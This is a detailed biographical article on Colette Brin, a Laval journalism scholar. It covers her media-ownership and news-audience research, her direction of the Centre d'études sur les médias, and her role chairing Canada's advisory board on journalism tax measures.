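# Colette Brin: journalism scholar at Université Laval and director of the Centre d'études sur les médias

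## Who is Colette Brin, and what posts has she held?

Colette Brin is a journalism scholar and full professor in the Département d'information et de communication at Université Laval, a French-language university in Quebec City. She also directs the Centre d'études sur les médias (CEM), a nonprofit media research unit founded in 1992. She studies how technology, ownership and public policy change journalism, and how people follow the news or stop following it.

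Brin also leads the Canadian study for the Digital News Report, a yearly international survey of how people get and judge news, run by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. She co-leads the arts, media and cultural diversity group of Obvia, a Quebec-based research network on the societal effects of AI and digital technology. In 2020 she became chair of the federal board that advises the Canada Revenue Agency on which news organisations qualify for journalism tax measures. She has been a visiting fellow at the Reuters Institute and is a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a group of researchers who assess threats to reliable information worldwide.

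### Education and academic career

Brin's profiles at the Reuters Institute and IPIE, and her author note at the magazine Policy Options, cover her career only from her professorship onward. They don't give her degrees, thesis title or date of appointment, and none mentions a job in journalism. Her education and any early work as a reporter therefore remain unconfirmed. IPIE lists her under communications and political science, but these are her current fields and aren't evidence of a degree in either.

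Two sources roughly date the start of Brin's career. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, in its biography *Colette Brin*, credits her with a research career of almost 30 years. The biography lists her collection on AI, culture and media as her latest book, which dates the text to the mid-2020s and the start of her research career to the second half of the 1990s. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Brin told Canadian parliamentarians that the state of the news media had been at the heart of her work at Laval for over 20 years. She spoke after Meta removed news from its platforms in Canada, so no earlier than autumn 2023, which means she was at Laval by the early 2000s at the latest. She may have spent the few years between these two starting points in doctoral study, in a post elsewhere or in earlier work at Laval. Her testimony does not establish exactly when she joined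 the faculty, since she was describing her work there "as a scholar and educator".

Brin was an associate professor, the middle rank in Canada, when she and Walter Soderlund published an article on convergence, the merging of once separate newsrooms and platforms. By 2016 she was a full professor (*professeure titulaire*), the top rank, and already director of the CEM, according to the author note to an article she wrote with Simon Van Vliet.

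Much of her work in these years was collaborative. With Soderlund, Lydia Miljan and Kai Hildebrandt, she wrote a book on cross-media ownership, meaning one company's control of several kinds of media. Her author note for the book is on the Canadian Digital Library Collection's *Brin Colette* page. According to Policy Options, she also co-edited a 2016 collection on journalism in crisis and sat on the advisory panel for *The Shattered Mirror*, a 2017 report on Canadian news from the Public Policy Forum, a think tank. For general readers, she co-wrote *Voici comment les données d’audience façonnent le journalisme canadien* (Brin, 2024), on how audience data shape Canadian journalism. It was written for The Conversation, an outlet where academics explain their research, and Laval's news site republished it in March 2024. Laval's editors identified her by her faculty, the Faculté des lettres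 et des sciences humaines.

### The Centre d'études sur les médias

Brin described the CEM to the parliamentarians as "a non-profit research and knowledge transfer organization". In Canadian universities, knowledge transfer means sharing research findings with people who can use them, who in the CEM's case are mostly journalists, media managers and officials. A director runs the centre, which also has a separate board of directors with its own president.

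The imprint of *Les médias et la crise étudiante* (Sauvageau and Thibault, February 2014) lists the centre's leadership shortly before Brin took over. The study's first author, Florian Sauvageau, a professor emeritus at Laval, was president of the board, and Pierre Trudel, a specialist in media law, was director. Quebec's ministry of culture and communications supported the centre financially.

The board of the Centre d'études sur les médias (CEM) has included news executives as well as academics. One was Paule Beaugrand-Champagne, who had run the public educational broadcaster Télé-Québec and been editor-in-chief of the *Journal de Montréal*. According to the Conseil de presse du Québec's announcement, *Présidence du CPQ*, she was on the CEM board in 2014 when she became the first woman to head the council, which rules on complaints against the province's media. Alain Saulnier, a former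 head of news at Radio-Canada, was later the CEM's acting president. Carole Beaulieu, a former editor of the magazine *L'actualité*, and the communication scholar Jean Charron have since joined the board.

The CEM studies the media with a government grant, which can raise questions about its independence. The issue became relevant in late 2014, when the National Assembly was debating whether the owner of a media group should sit as an elected member. The debate centred on Pierre Karl Péladeau, the controlling shareholder of Québecor, who sat for the opposition Parti Québécois. On December 3, the government said it would ask a research group to examine the subject. On December 18, the CEM announced that it intended to study press concentration and its effects on democratic life, including the question before the Assembly. *Le Centre d'études sur les médias se penchera…* (2014), a release from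 the office of Jean-Marc Fournier, the minister responsible for access to information and democratic reform, welcomed the news and accused the Parti Québécois of wilful blindness. It also said that the centre would pay for the project with its own money, from non-governmental sources.

A study of an opposition politician's business interests, done at the government's prompting, would have had little credibility if the government had also paid for it. The ministry's grant paid for part of the centre's general work, but the release shows that the CEM had other income. The release is the minister's account, however, and it doesn't give the amount or name the donors.

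The study by Sauvageau and Thibault is a good example of how the centre works. It examined coverage of the 2012 Quebec student strike, a dispute over tuition fees that lasted more than four months and drew hundreds of complaints about media bias. CEM researchers went through the coverage in four Montreal dailies from February 13 to June 23 and judged whether each item favoured one side. They rated 82% of the news stories, profiles and interviews as neutral. The figures for late-evening television bulletins were 78% at TVA and 75% at Radio-Canada. The researchers noted that a story could count as slanted because the event itself reflected badly on somebody, through no fault of the reporter. They also gave the most slanted pieces to three outside readers, who found the news coverage fairly good overall but said some writers tended to mix opinion into factual reports.

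The dailies offered little explanation. Analysis took up 1% of the coverage in the *Journal de Montréal*, 2% in *La Presse*, 4% in *The Gazette* and 7% in *Le Devoir*. To find out how the public saw the coverage, the centre convened six discussion groups in Quebec City and Montreal in June 2012, with 59 people in three age bands. Most had followed the crisis closely, but many admitted that they still did not understand what it was about. Sauvageau and Thibault acknowledge that the groups do not amount to a poll, and group discussions cannot prove that thin analysis caused the confusion. Still, the two methods together revealed a problem that a count of biased articles would have missed. Brin did not write this study, but it is close to her own concerns. She urged the parliamentarians to treat citizens as "the starting point and the end point" of any debate about the news.

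In *Nos publications*, the Centre d'études sur les médias now sorts its research into five lines: economics, journalism, policy, publics and trends. Much of this research is record-keeping. The menu around the page *Nature de l'offre* links to profiles of whole sectors, from weekly papers to radio, and of companies such as Québecor, Cogeco, Postmedia and Rogers. Under trends, the centre tracks household equipment, spending on media and communications, and the use of online audio and video. The boundaries between the lines are loose. For example, the centre filed its Digital News Report summaries under publics in 2022 and under journalism from 2023 to 2025.

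Brin became director between February 2014, when Trudel held the post, and 2016. Her biographies give no starting date. Trudel is the last known director before her, but she may not have succeeded him directly.

The clearest change since then is in how the centre surveys the public. From 2007 to 2015, the Centre d'études sur les médias ran five surveys of its own. In 2016 it became the Canadian partner of the Digital News Report, an international survey that first included Canadian data that year. The partnership gives the centre yearly results on questions that respondents in other countries also answer, though it probably has less control over the questionnaire. The timing fits Brin's arrival, and she leads the Canadian study, but the dates alone do not establish that the move was her idea.

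The Centre d'études sur les médias has continued its local research alongside the international survey. It has interviewed 28 Quebecers from varied backgrounds about their relationship with the news, and Brin told the parliamentarians of several qualitative studies, particularly of young adults. Within weeks of Meta's removal of news, the centre surveyed Quebecers about it. The centre has also published at least three editions of a periodic overview of Quebec's news media.

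### Obvia

Obvia, the international observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, is a Quebec-based network of researchers organized into thematic groups called axes. Brin co-leads the axis on arts, media and cultural diversity with the jurist Véronique Guèvremont, her co-editor on the AI collection.

According to Obvia's *Arts, media and cultural diversity* page, the group covers AI as a tool for making interactive works, as a channel for information (including false information), and as both a help and a hindrance to cultural diversity. Its events have mostly concerned culture and law, with sessions on copyright, animation and photorealistic film, the metaverse, and how readers find Quebec books online, as well as a lunchtime series on UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions. A smaller share of the programme deals with news, the
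 part closest to Brin's own research. The group's publications include one on the stakes of AI for culture and news media in Quebec and another on public service media (broadcasters with a public mandate, such as CBC/Radio-Canada).

The page does not name the group's leads or say when they were appointed. Brin's connection with Obvia goes back at least to a web conference on the first wave of COVID-19 and the many false claims that came with it. The group held its first annual seminar on April 13 and 14, 2022, with five talks on culture, media and AI. She may have been co-lead by then, but neither event shows whether she was. The Reuters Institute calls her co-chair, while IPIE calls her co-lead.

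### Oxford and the international panel

Brin was a visiting fellow at the Reuters Institute, which produces the Digital News Report and had worked with the CEM since 2016. According to the institute, her stay focused on AI initiatives in public service media and young people's engagement with news. She was also a visiting academic associate of Green Templeton College. The notice for a talk she gave in Oxford, *AI in Quebec Newsrooms*, lists both titles. The talk was about the caution of Quebec's news media towards AI, and Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the Reuters Institute, moderated it.

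The talk, and at least part of the fellowship, most likely took place in late 2025 or in 2026. Neither the profile nor the notice is dated, but Obvia lists its events from newest to oldest, and the talk appears above a session that looked back on MONDIACULT, UNESCO's world conference on cultural policy, held in autumn 2025. The Reuters Institute's profile describes the work as still to come and gives no end date, so it is unclear whether she was still a fellow in late 2026.

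IPIE's listing is undated too, and it does not record when she joined.

The evidence for her other posts is stronger. The most recent datable biography, the notice for the Oxford talk, lists her as professor at Laval, director of the CEM, coordinator of the Canadian study for the Digital News Report and co-lead at Obvia. No biography suggests that she has left any of these posts. The notice omits the federal advisory board, so the evidence that she chaired it is her testimony to the parliamentarians, and whether she remained chair to the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

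## What has she found about how journalists work and how people follow the news?

### Convergence and cross-media ownership

Around 2000, several Canadian companies came to own both newspapers and a television network. Canwest Global, for example, paid $3.2 billion for most of the Hollinger newspaper chain and half of the *National Post*, as Taube recalls in *Buying up the Free Press* (2012). Critics feared that newsrooms with the same owner would share stories and leave the public with fewer versions of the news. In 2006 Brin, Soderlund, Miljan and Hildebrandt began a project to test this.

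Brin explained the design in a paper presented at a Montreal conference in 2013 and published in CRICIS's *Concentration des médias, changements technologiques, pluralisme de l'information* (2014). The team took four weeks of general news from 2007, leaving out sport, culture and weather. They studied three groups that owned both television and newspapers: CTVglobemedia (CTV and *The Globe and Mail*), Canwest (Global and the *National Post*) and Québecor (TVA and the *Journal de Montréal*). They compared these with outlets that had no such ties, which were CBC television, the *Winnipeg Free Press* and the *Chronicle Herald* in English, and Radio-Canada television, *La Presse* and *Le Devoir* in French. Coders looked for pairs of television and newspaper items on the same subject, then rated how alike each pair was in its opening, facts, vocabulary, sources and slant.

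The researchers expected more resemblance under common ownership, most of all at Canwest, which had announced plans to share content. They expected the least at Québecor, because the federal broadcasting regulator had barred the TVA and *Journal* newsrooms from working together.

They found no merged newsroom in Canada in 2007 and no story in the sample that a company had produced for both media. The jointly owned outlets didn't cover the same subjects significantly more often than the others did. At Québecor, coders rated the openings as very similar in 29.8% of pairs, against 20.1% in the French comparison group, and the facts reported as very similar in 17.9%, against 13.6%. In English, they rated the vocabulary as very similar in 8.6% of the jointly owned pairs and 1.8% of the others. These differences were statistically significant but weak, and on some measures the unrelated outlets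 were more alike. Brin suggested that the unrelated English-language outlets may have used the same dispatches from The Canadian Press, a news agency that Canwest had left by then. She also suggested that newsrooms copy each other whoever owns them.

Québecor's newsrooms were expected to differ the most, yet on two measures they resembled each other more than those in the comparison group did. The prediction about Canwest remains unresolved because Brin's paper combines the two English-language groups.

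*Cross-Media Ownership and Democratic Practice in Canada* (Soderlund, Brin and colleagues, 2012) is the book-length account of the research. The publisher advertised it as laying fears of content convergence to rest. Brin drew a milder conclusion from the results. She called for some caution about the effects of cross-ownership and said the study should be repeated with websites and mobile platforms included.

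Taube, a newspaper columnist and former speechwriter for Prime Minister Stephen Harper, reviewed the book for the *Literary Review of Canada*. He called it important and well researched, and agreed that various concerns "may have been overstated". He also concluded that each outlet's identity and democratic principles seemed to have survived intact, which is a broad conclusion to draw from four weeks of matched stories. Media scholars also reviewed the book, including Bélair-Gagnon (2013) in the journal *Journalism*.

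The industry was already changing by the time the book came out. In 2009 and 2010 the team interviewed 17 managers, journalists, regulators, academics and union officials. Few were surprised that companies had shared so little content, given regulation, labour agreements and resistance inside newsrooms. But a Québecor spokesperson described detailed plans to pool content through QMI, the group's own news agency. Québecor had left The Canadian Press in 2009, and some interviewees argued that groups with their own material would offer more variety. Others thought that having fewer journalists could only reduce variety.

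Brin then studied staffing at seven French-language newsrooms in Montreal from 2008 to 2011, with Marilou Saint-Pierre and funding from the CEM. They sent questionnaires to managers and union representatives, interviewed the people who answered, and read the labour agreements. The changes varied widely:

- The *Journal de Montréal* went from 133 newsroom employees to 34 after a two-year lockout.
- *La Presse* cut its staff by about 15%.
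- The Canadian Press grew by more than 25%, TVA by about 10% and *Le Devoir* by less than 5%.
- At Radio-Canada, by far the largest employer, the union reported growth of about 15% and the manager a cut of about 5%.

The estimates for TVA, The Canadian Press and the *Journal* come only from the union side because managers there did not take part. The disagreement at Radio-Canada is a reason to treat these estimates with care. Some of the growth was also in insecure jobs.

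Journalists' work changed more consistently than the number of jobs. By 2011, most journalists in every newsroom except TVA's worked for both the website and the original medium, though Brin had no precise figure for Radio-Canada. In many newsrooms this meant a heavier workload. At the *Journal* and The Canadian Press, permanent employees with less than five years' seniority lost their protection from layoffs due to new technology. QMI took over routine coverage such as press conferences, while the *Journal*'s reporters concentrated on features and investigations.

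Public and independent outlets were using many of the same strategies as the conglomerates. To explain this, Brin drew on Jean Charron and Jean de Bonville's theory of "hypercompetition", from a 2004 book on the nature and transformation of journalism that she produced with them. In this theory, each outlet constantly adjusts to its rivals, copying them in some ways and setting itself apart in others. Brin concluded that mergers may speed up change across the whole media system, with diffuse and indirect effects. If so, the 2007 comparison could have missed part of the effect, because the independent outlets would have been changing too.

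### What journalists value and what they publish

Brin's later newsroom research compares journalists' ideals with their stories. She was one of the researchers behind *Epic snowmen, expert takes and audience orientation*, the opening article in the autumn 2022 issue of the Canadian journalism journal *Facts & Frictions*. The journal's editorial credits a team of eight from five institutions. Nicole Blanchett of Toronto Metropolitan University leads the Canadian team.

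The article comes from the Journalistic Role Performance project, which compares newsroom practice in 37 countries. The Canadian team wanted to know which roles journalists perform, how French and English media differ, and how Canada compares with other countries, as Toor explains in *Journalism faculty and students collaborate on renowned international research project* (2023). They coded more than 3,700 stories that 12 national outlets published in 2020. They also surveyed journalists about which roles mattered to them and how often their newsrooms performed those roles, and interviewed some of the journalists.

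Blanchett and Anna Maria Moubayed, a research assistant on the project, summarised the results in *A global study on pandemic-era news explores the gap between journalists' ideals*, published in J-Source. Their ranking compares how common each role was in Canadian stories and in stories from the other countries.

| Role | What it looks like in a story | Canada's rank among 37 countries |
|---|---|---|
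| Civic | Citizens' views, rights and reactions to political decisions | 2 |
| Interventionist | The journalist interprets events or has an explicit voice | 3 |
| Service | Practical advice and information for daily life | 5 |
| Infotainment | Storytelling, emotion and other devices from entertainment | 8 |
| Watchdog | Scrutiny of people in power | 10 |
| Loyal facilitator | Support for those in power or a flattering picture of the country | 23 |

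The watchdog role had the widest gap between ideals and practice. Canadian journalists performed it more than journalists in most other countries, but much less than those surveyed believed. Interviewees blamed a lack of time and staff, and one said that job descriptions now seemed to require "a superhero". Brin had also found heavier workloads in Montreal a decade earlier, but neither study measured whether workload reduces investigative reporting. The survey used in the gap analysis was also fairly small, with 113 responses that met the international project's requirements.

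The high rank for intervention may partly reflect how it was measured. Coders counted qualifying adjectives as a sign of intervention, so "epic" for a giant snowman counted just as "apocalypse" did for a budget. Blanchett and Moubayed acknowledge this problem and think that Canadian intervention is mostly interpretation, with little personal opinion. If so, the finding is easier to reconcile with *Just Who Do Canadian Journalists Think They Are*, a separate study based on interviews with 352 journalists, who leaned towards detached observation and neutral reporting.

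Infotainment has a similar difficulty, because a relative's anger over a death in custody counts towards it as emotion, even in a serious report. Blanchett, Brin and Duncan (2024) looked more closely at the roles that cater to audiences. They found that Canadian journalists often entertain to educate, and rejected the idea that any of these roles is bad in itself.

The team found few differences between the two language groups. English-language stories contained more emotion, more citizens' voices and more references to local impact. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more regional reporting in Quebec. French-language outlets were slightly more sensational. Only three of the 12 outlets were French-language (TVA's late newscast, a Radio-Canada radio programme and *La Presse*), which is a narrow base for conclusions about French-language journalism.

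The data came only from 2020, an unusual year because of the pandemic. Canadian stories cited experts twice as often as the average elsewhere, and the sample included many articles on masks and hand sanitizer. The former journalists on the team considered expert comment normal in Canadian news, but without data from other years, the team could not tell whether the result reflected habit or the pandemic. *New study launching of how journalists do their jobs* (Blanchett, 2025) announced a new round of research to update the results.

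### How Canadians get their news

Brin's audience research relies mainly on the Digital News Report, whose Canadian results go back to 2016. *Digital News Report Canada 2026 Data* (Brin, Charlton and Marois, 2026) presents the latest results. Sébastien Charlton coordinates the work at the CEM, where Annie Marois is a research assistant.

The polling company YouGov collects the answers online. In January and February 2026, it questioned 2,059 Canadian adults, 1,655 Anglophones and 404 Francophones, according to the Centre d'études sur les médias' *News Consumption Habits in Canada* (2026). It then recruited more Francophones to build a separate French sample of 1,026. The national figures use the original 2,059 people, and the figures for Francophones use the sample of 1,026. YouGov weights the results to match the adult population.

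Weighting can't fully make up for the people an online panel misses. YouGov chooses respondents at random, but only from people who have signed up for its panel. Brin and colleagues warn that people without internet access, who tend to be older, poorer or less educated, are likely to be underrepresented. The survey also relies on people's memory of the past week, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as news.

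The table gives the Canadian results for every second year, as percentages of respondents. The source figures cover sources used in the week before the survey, and people could name more than one.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust most news most of the time | 55 | 58 | 44 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
| Television | 71 | 67 | 60 | 58 | 53 | 49 |
| News websites and apps | 58 | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 47 |
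| Social media | 48 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| Print newspapers and magazines | 36 | 31 | 25 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Paid for online news in the past year | 9 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Two changes in the survey's method make these trends harder to interpret. In 2019 the survey introduced quotas to reach more people with less formal education. Until 2020, it also screened out anyone who had not followed the news in the previous month. Ending the screening does not explain the fall in trust, which was 11 points from 2016 to 2020, before the change, and another eight from 2021 to 2026, after it. The quotas may explain some of the earlier drop.

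Small yearly changes mean much less, because even with true random samples of about 2,000 people, the margin of error on a year-to-year change in trust would be about three points. The fall from 39% in 2025 to 37% in 2026 could therefore be due to chance.

In 2016, 55% of both English and French speakers trusted most news. By 2026, that had fallen to 35% of Anglophones and 44% of Francophones. Both groups trust particular outlets more than news in general. Among those who know the broadcasters, 72% of Francophones consider Radio-Canada's news trustworthy and 62% of Anglophones say the same of CBC News. The questions about outlets used a different scale, so it's uncertain how much more people trust them, but low trust in "most news" clearly doesn't mean that people distrust every source.

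Ratings also varied by political leaning. Respondents on the right were more likely to say the media did a bad job than a good one on all six topics in the survey, by 25 points on immigration. Respondents on the left were equally likely to give either answer on immigration, but good ratings led by 31 points on coverage of Donald Trump's second presidency.

Social media overtook television in 2026 as the most widely used news source among Canadians. Internationally, social and video networks also passed both television and news websites on average for the first time, as Nielsen notes in *2026 Digital News Report out* (2026). Trust in news also reached a record low across the international survey, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026). Canadian factors alone are therefore unlikely to explain either trend.

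The national figure combines two language groups with different habits. More Francophones still get news from television (55%) and news websites (50%) than from social media (47%). Television was named as the main news source by 44% of Francophones and social media by 23%, while 36% of Anglophones named social media and 32% television.

The rise of social media is surprising because Meta has blocked most news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023. The share of people using Facebook for news fell from 40% in 2022 to 29% in a 2023 survey taken before the block. It then fell to 25% before rising to 33% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a separate sample of 1,016 people in March, after a problem with the original data collection.

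News on social media does not have to come from a news organisation, which may explain part of the recovery. In 2026, 38% of respondents had followed news from influencers or other online creators in the past week. Many found these creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional outlets, but 30% considered them less trustworthy and 15% more trustworthy. Of those who get news on Facebook, 60% mostly come across it while doing something else.

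Few Canadians pay for online news. The 12% in the table includes people who get access through another subscription or because someone else pays. Only 7% have an ongoing digital news subscription of their own. Adults under 35 are more likely to pay than older adults (18% compared with 11%), although they use news websites slightly less.

News avoidance is far more common. In 2026, 70% of respondents said they actively tried to avoid the news at least occasionally, close to the 2022 level, after a dip to about 63% in 2023. The share who often did so rose from 12% to 15% over the same period. Yet 81% said they were at least somewhat interested in news, down from 86% in 2021, so many of those who avoid it must also be interested in it. Francophones avoid the news a little less than Anglophones and trust it more, but they are slightly less interested in it.

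## What part has she played in Canadian media policy?

### The study of politicians who own media

In 2015 Brin co-wrote the CEM's study of a problem new to modern Quebec, a party leader who controlled a large part of the province's media. Pierre Karl Péladeau, Québecor's controlling shareholder, won a seat in the National Assembly in April 2014 and became leader of the Parti Québécois, the official opposition, in May 2015. Some people feared that he would use his office to help his companies, and others that his media would help his party.

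Péladeau handed his Québecor holdings to trustees but told them not to sell. He also promised not to interfere in editorial decisions. In October 2014 the Assembly passed a motion that no member should control a media company. The Parti Québécois voted against it, and the motion could not bind Péladeau without a change to the members' code of ethics. That December, when the parties could not agree on the terms of a government-commissioned study, the CEM went ahead independently to stay out of the partisan dispute.

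Brin wrote *Réflexions et mise en contexte de la situation créée par l'élection* (2015) with Florian Sauvageau and the centre's secretary general, Daniel Giroux. They left Péladeau's financial interests to the Assembly and its ethics commissioner and concentrated on whether his media might favour his party. Pierre Trudel also contributed, and the title page discloses that he wrote a blog for Québecor's two dailies.

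The evidence of interference was mixed. In a database of 779 press council decisions, the researchers found only 16 about undue pressure from owners or managers, half of them at Québecor outlets. The council had rejected most of the complaints against Québecor. But in earlier research by others, Québecor's journalists said they worried more about management interference than journalists elsewhere did. The small number of formal complaints did not mean that journalists felt free of interference, especially as owners can exert influence indirectly, by setting budgets and choosing editors.

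The centre also included a question about Péladeau's double role in a September 2015 online poll of 1,000 people. Of the respondents, 43% said it made them trust Québecor's news media less, 7% said it made them trust them more, and 49% said it made no difference. Hugo Prévost, who covered the study's release for the website Pieuvre, read the study as showing that much of the public still disliked the mixing of the two roles. That fairly describes the 43%, but the largest group said their trust hadn't changed.

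The authors compared three kinds of remedy: legislation, measures inside the company, and leaving the matter to public debate and voters. They saw serious obstacles to legislation. A law could not apply to one company alone, Quebec had constitutional authority only over the written press, and the charters of rights protected owners' editorial freedom. Quebec governments had also dropped earlier proposals, including one from 2010 to create a legal title of professional journalist, after both owners and journalists opposed them.

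The study makes no formal recommendations, because the authors did not think that was their role. But they clearly favoured action by the company. They thought Québecor's board of directors still had time to find a transparent way to calm the public's fears. They also thought a proposal by Jacques Rivet, a professor at Laval, deserved further study. He had proposed a contract that would give the heads of Québecor's newsrooms full control over the news, with a "public editor" to assess each year whether the company was respecting it. Péladeau left politics in May 2016, five months after the study came out, which removed the immediate conflict.

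### From ownership to survival

By 2015, Brin and her co-authors doubted that another inquiry into press concentration would achieve much, because the traditional media were large but increasingly fragile. Her next two policy projects were about how to help journalism survive.

Brin co-edited *Journalism in Crisis* (2016), a collection by scholars, journalists and activists. The contributors look to public policy to support democratic journalism, instead of waiting for new technology or a new business model to save it. Their proposals are not necessarily Brin's.

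*The Shattered Mirror*, a 2017 report from the Public Policy Forum, made more specific proposals. Its title recalls *The Uncertain Mirror*, a 1970 Senate report that criticised concentrated ownership when press owners were making huge profits. By 2017 those profits were disappearing as advertising moved to Google and Facebook. The forum proposed changing the tax rules to favour advertising in outlets that produce Canadian news, and using the revenue for a journalism fund. It also wanted to make it easier for charities to finance news, give The Canadian Press a larger role in local coverage, and end advertising on the CBC's digital news services. Brin sat on the advisory panel, which gave her a voice in the work but does not establish that she agreed with every proposal.

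The federal government chose a different main measure in its 2019 budget, a subsidy for newsroom wages, but it did let nonprofit news organisations receive charitable donations.

### How the journalism tax measures work

A news organisation must first apply to the Canada Revenue Agency to become a "qualified Canadian journalism organization". This designation is required for all three tax measures, each of which has further conditions. Finance officials told MPs that broadcasters would be eligible for only one of the three, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

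The Independent Advisory Board on Eligibility for Journalism Tax Measures, which Brin chaired, then examines a sample of the applicant's work. Its *Annual Report 2022-2023* lists three things that it assesses:

- whether the organisation produces original news on an ongoing basis;
- whether it regularly employs at least two journalists who are at arm's length from it;
- whether it is significantly engaged in producing content for government bodies, or content that promotes or reports on the activities of particular people or organisations.

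The test of original news separates outlets that do their own reporting from those that mostly republish other people's. To judge this fairly, the board usually avoids samples from the summer and the end of the year, when newsrooms produce less. The board then sends a written recommendation to the minister of national revenue, who does not have to follow it. An organisation that fails can submit new material and ask the agency to reconsider, and the board assesses that material too.

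Successful applicants gain access to these measures:

| Measure | Who benefits | What it provides | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tax credit | Eligible news organisations | A share of newsroom wages, 25% at first and then 35% | From 2019, with the 35% rate for 2023 to 2026 |
| Digital subscription credit | Subscribers to eligible outlets | A 15% personal tax credit on the cost | Subscriptions paid for from 2020 to 2024 |
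| Registered journalism organisation | Nonprofit news organisations | The right to issue tax receipts for donations | From 2020 |

The labour credit is refundable, so a newspaper that owes no tax still receives the money. It originally covered 25% of up to $55,000 of an employee's annual pay, for a maximum of $13,750 per person. In 2024 Parliament permanently raised the wage ceiling to $85,000 and raised the rate to 35% for four years, retroactive to 2023. The maximum is now $29,750. For a reporter who earns $60,000, the employer receives $21,000. The higher rate was due to end on December 31, 2026. A return to 25% would lower the maximum to $21,250.

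The designation is now also used outside the tax system. It is one of the criteria for a share of the money that Google pays to Canadian news media under the Online News Act. Ontario has told its four largest government agencies to spend 25% of their advertising budgets with designated organisations in the province. The board's *Rapport annuel 2024-2025* links these changes, along with the more generous credit, to a rise in applications. The board issued 69 recommendations that year, covering 147 publications, compared with 36 cases and 68 publications two years earlier.

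It is harder to establish whether the money saves journalism. In the 2024–25 report, Brin cited local publishers who had agreed at a conference that government programmes paid for one or two extra journalists on average, a large difference in a newsroom of six or fewer. But the publishers were beneficiaries, and their estimate combined the labour credit with two other programmes. Brin acknowledged that closures still outnumbered launches.

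### Her years as chair

The government set up the board in March 2020 with five members, all current or retired journalism school teachers, according to the Government of Canada's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice on emergency help for publishers. The board's biographies also list Brin as a former journalist in Manitoba, at the newspaper *La Liberté* and at Radio-Canada. Her other profiles don't include these jobs.

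In March 2023 the government renewed her term for three years. The board reached its full size of seven in September 2024, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *New members appointed to the Independent Advisory Board on Eligibility for Journalism* (2024). In her foreword to the 2024–25 report, Brin wrote that she would leave in September, which from the report's date means September 2025, before the end of her second term. She gave no reason, and she has almost certainly left since.

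### The objection that state aid threatens press independence

Under these measures, the government helps pay the wages of journalists who are supposed to scrutinise it, and its cabinet chooses the people who advise on which newsrooms qualify. Critics fear that outlets will soften their coverage of the government to protect their income, or that readers will suspect them of doing so.

When the measures were new, an MP asked whether similar aid in other countries had compromised a free press. An official from the Department of Finance acknowledged that people had raised the concern, but said the evidence suggested that news organisations "jealously guard their independence" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #203 for Finance in the 42nd Parliament, 1st Session*).

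The argument came up again when Brin appeared before the Commons heritage committee (Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence*, 2024). Jen Gerson, an independent journalist and co-founder of the news site The Line, warned that Canada was heading towards "turning the private media into the public media". Sue Gardner, a former head of CBC.ca, described a receptionist who said that any government involvement in the news destroyed her trust in it. April Lindgren, a journalism professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, answered that research had found subsidised private media no less critical of government than unsubsidised media. She cited the newspaper chain Postmedia, which had received a lot of federal money but was not friendly to the Liberal government.

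Lindgren's reply deals with what newspapers publish, so it does little to address the case of Gardner's receptionist, whose distrust did not depend on any change in coverage. Brin described a similar gap between public perception and coverage at the same meeting. She said that during the pandemic many people believed the media were complicit with the government, even as journalists published investigations that criticised it.

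The board's rules offer some protection. None of its three criteria concerns an outlet's political views, and its members come from journalism and universities. But the minister can reject its advice, so the final decision still lies with a politician the applicants may cover. Tax and privacy laws also require the board to keep applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether it treats critical outlets fairly.

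The board's distance from the news industry is also in question. In 2019 the government consulted an expert panel whose members came from publishers' groups, a journalists' association and a union, among others. The panel thought the tax agency could run the measures "without need of an official body to certify news outlets", with an advisory body to answer questions about journalism. Three of its members (Bob Cox, Pierre-Paul Noreau and Brenda O'Farrell) later joined Brin's board, and O'Farrell edited two community newspapers while serving on it. Members like these know how newsrooms work, but publishers are also the main beneficiaries of the credit. The board's reports for 2022–23 and 2024–25 contain no explanation of what happens when a member has a link to an applicant or its competitors.

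### Her testimony on the future of news

Brin appeared before the heritage committee on February 13, 2024, at its first meeting on whether to hold a national forum on the media. She spoke as director of the CEM and declined to comment on the tax credits because of her role on the board.

She described an economic and structural crisis that had also become a crisis of trust and relevance, and relevance worried her most. She argued that a new business model would achieve little if news had no place in people's daily lives or if they avoided it, as many respondents to her surveys do. She wanted the committee to support journalists and news companies, but to base its measures on what citizens need.

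She therefore suggested more support for local and regional print and broadcast media, including community outlets. She also wanted targeted help for media and civil society groups that try to reach particular audiences, especially young people, in ways that suit their habits. For journalists and students, she proposed continuing education and paid internships, which were getting harder to find outside the cities.

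Lindgren's figures supported the emphasis on local news. More than 500 local outlets had closed in 15 years, and only about half as many had opened. Yet in a government poll, about 56% of respondents thought the number of outlets had stayed the same over the past decade. Lindgren suggested a searchable directory of local news sources, and Brin liked the idea.

When MPs asked about disinformation, Brin opposed oversight or censorship of problematic voices. She said that new sources would replace any that a government silenced, and that rules on removing content risked either suppressing legitimate material or acting after the harm was done. She preferred to strengthen reliable news and teach media literacy, in schools and elsewhere. This approach does not address how to reach people who already distrust reliable sources. She acknowledged that difficulty when she said that disinformation erodes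 trust in journalists.

The committee published its report, *The Holding of a National Forum on the Media*, in November 2024. According to the text on the House of Commons website, the committee heard 17 witnesses over six meetings. The text quotes Brin on access to reliable news as a condition of democracy.

### Meta's block on news

Brin discussed her board's work with parliamentarians while they were studying Bill C-18, which became the Online News Act. The act was meant to make the largest platforms pay news organisations for the news they carry. Google agreed to contribute $100 million a year, but Meta blocked news in Canada instead.

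She told the heritage committee that Meta's response was "extreme and problematic". But she said that social media platforms had a useful role in democratic life and that people could use them critically to follow the news. She asked MPs not to blame young adults for getting news there, since they had grown up with these services. In the CEM's survey of Quebecers about the block, most respondents knew about it and felt affected, and a third had already changed how they kept informed.

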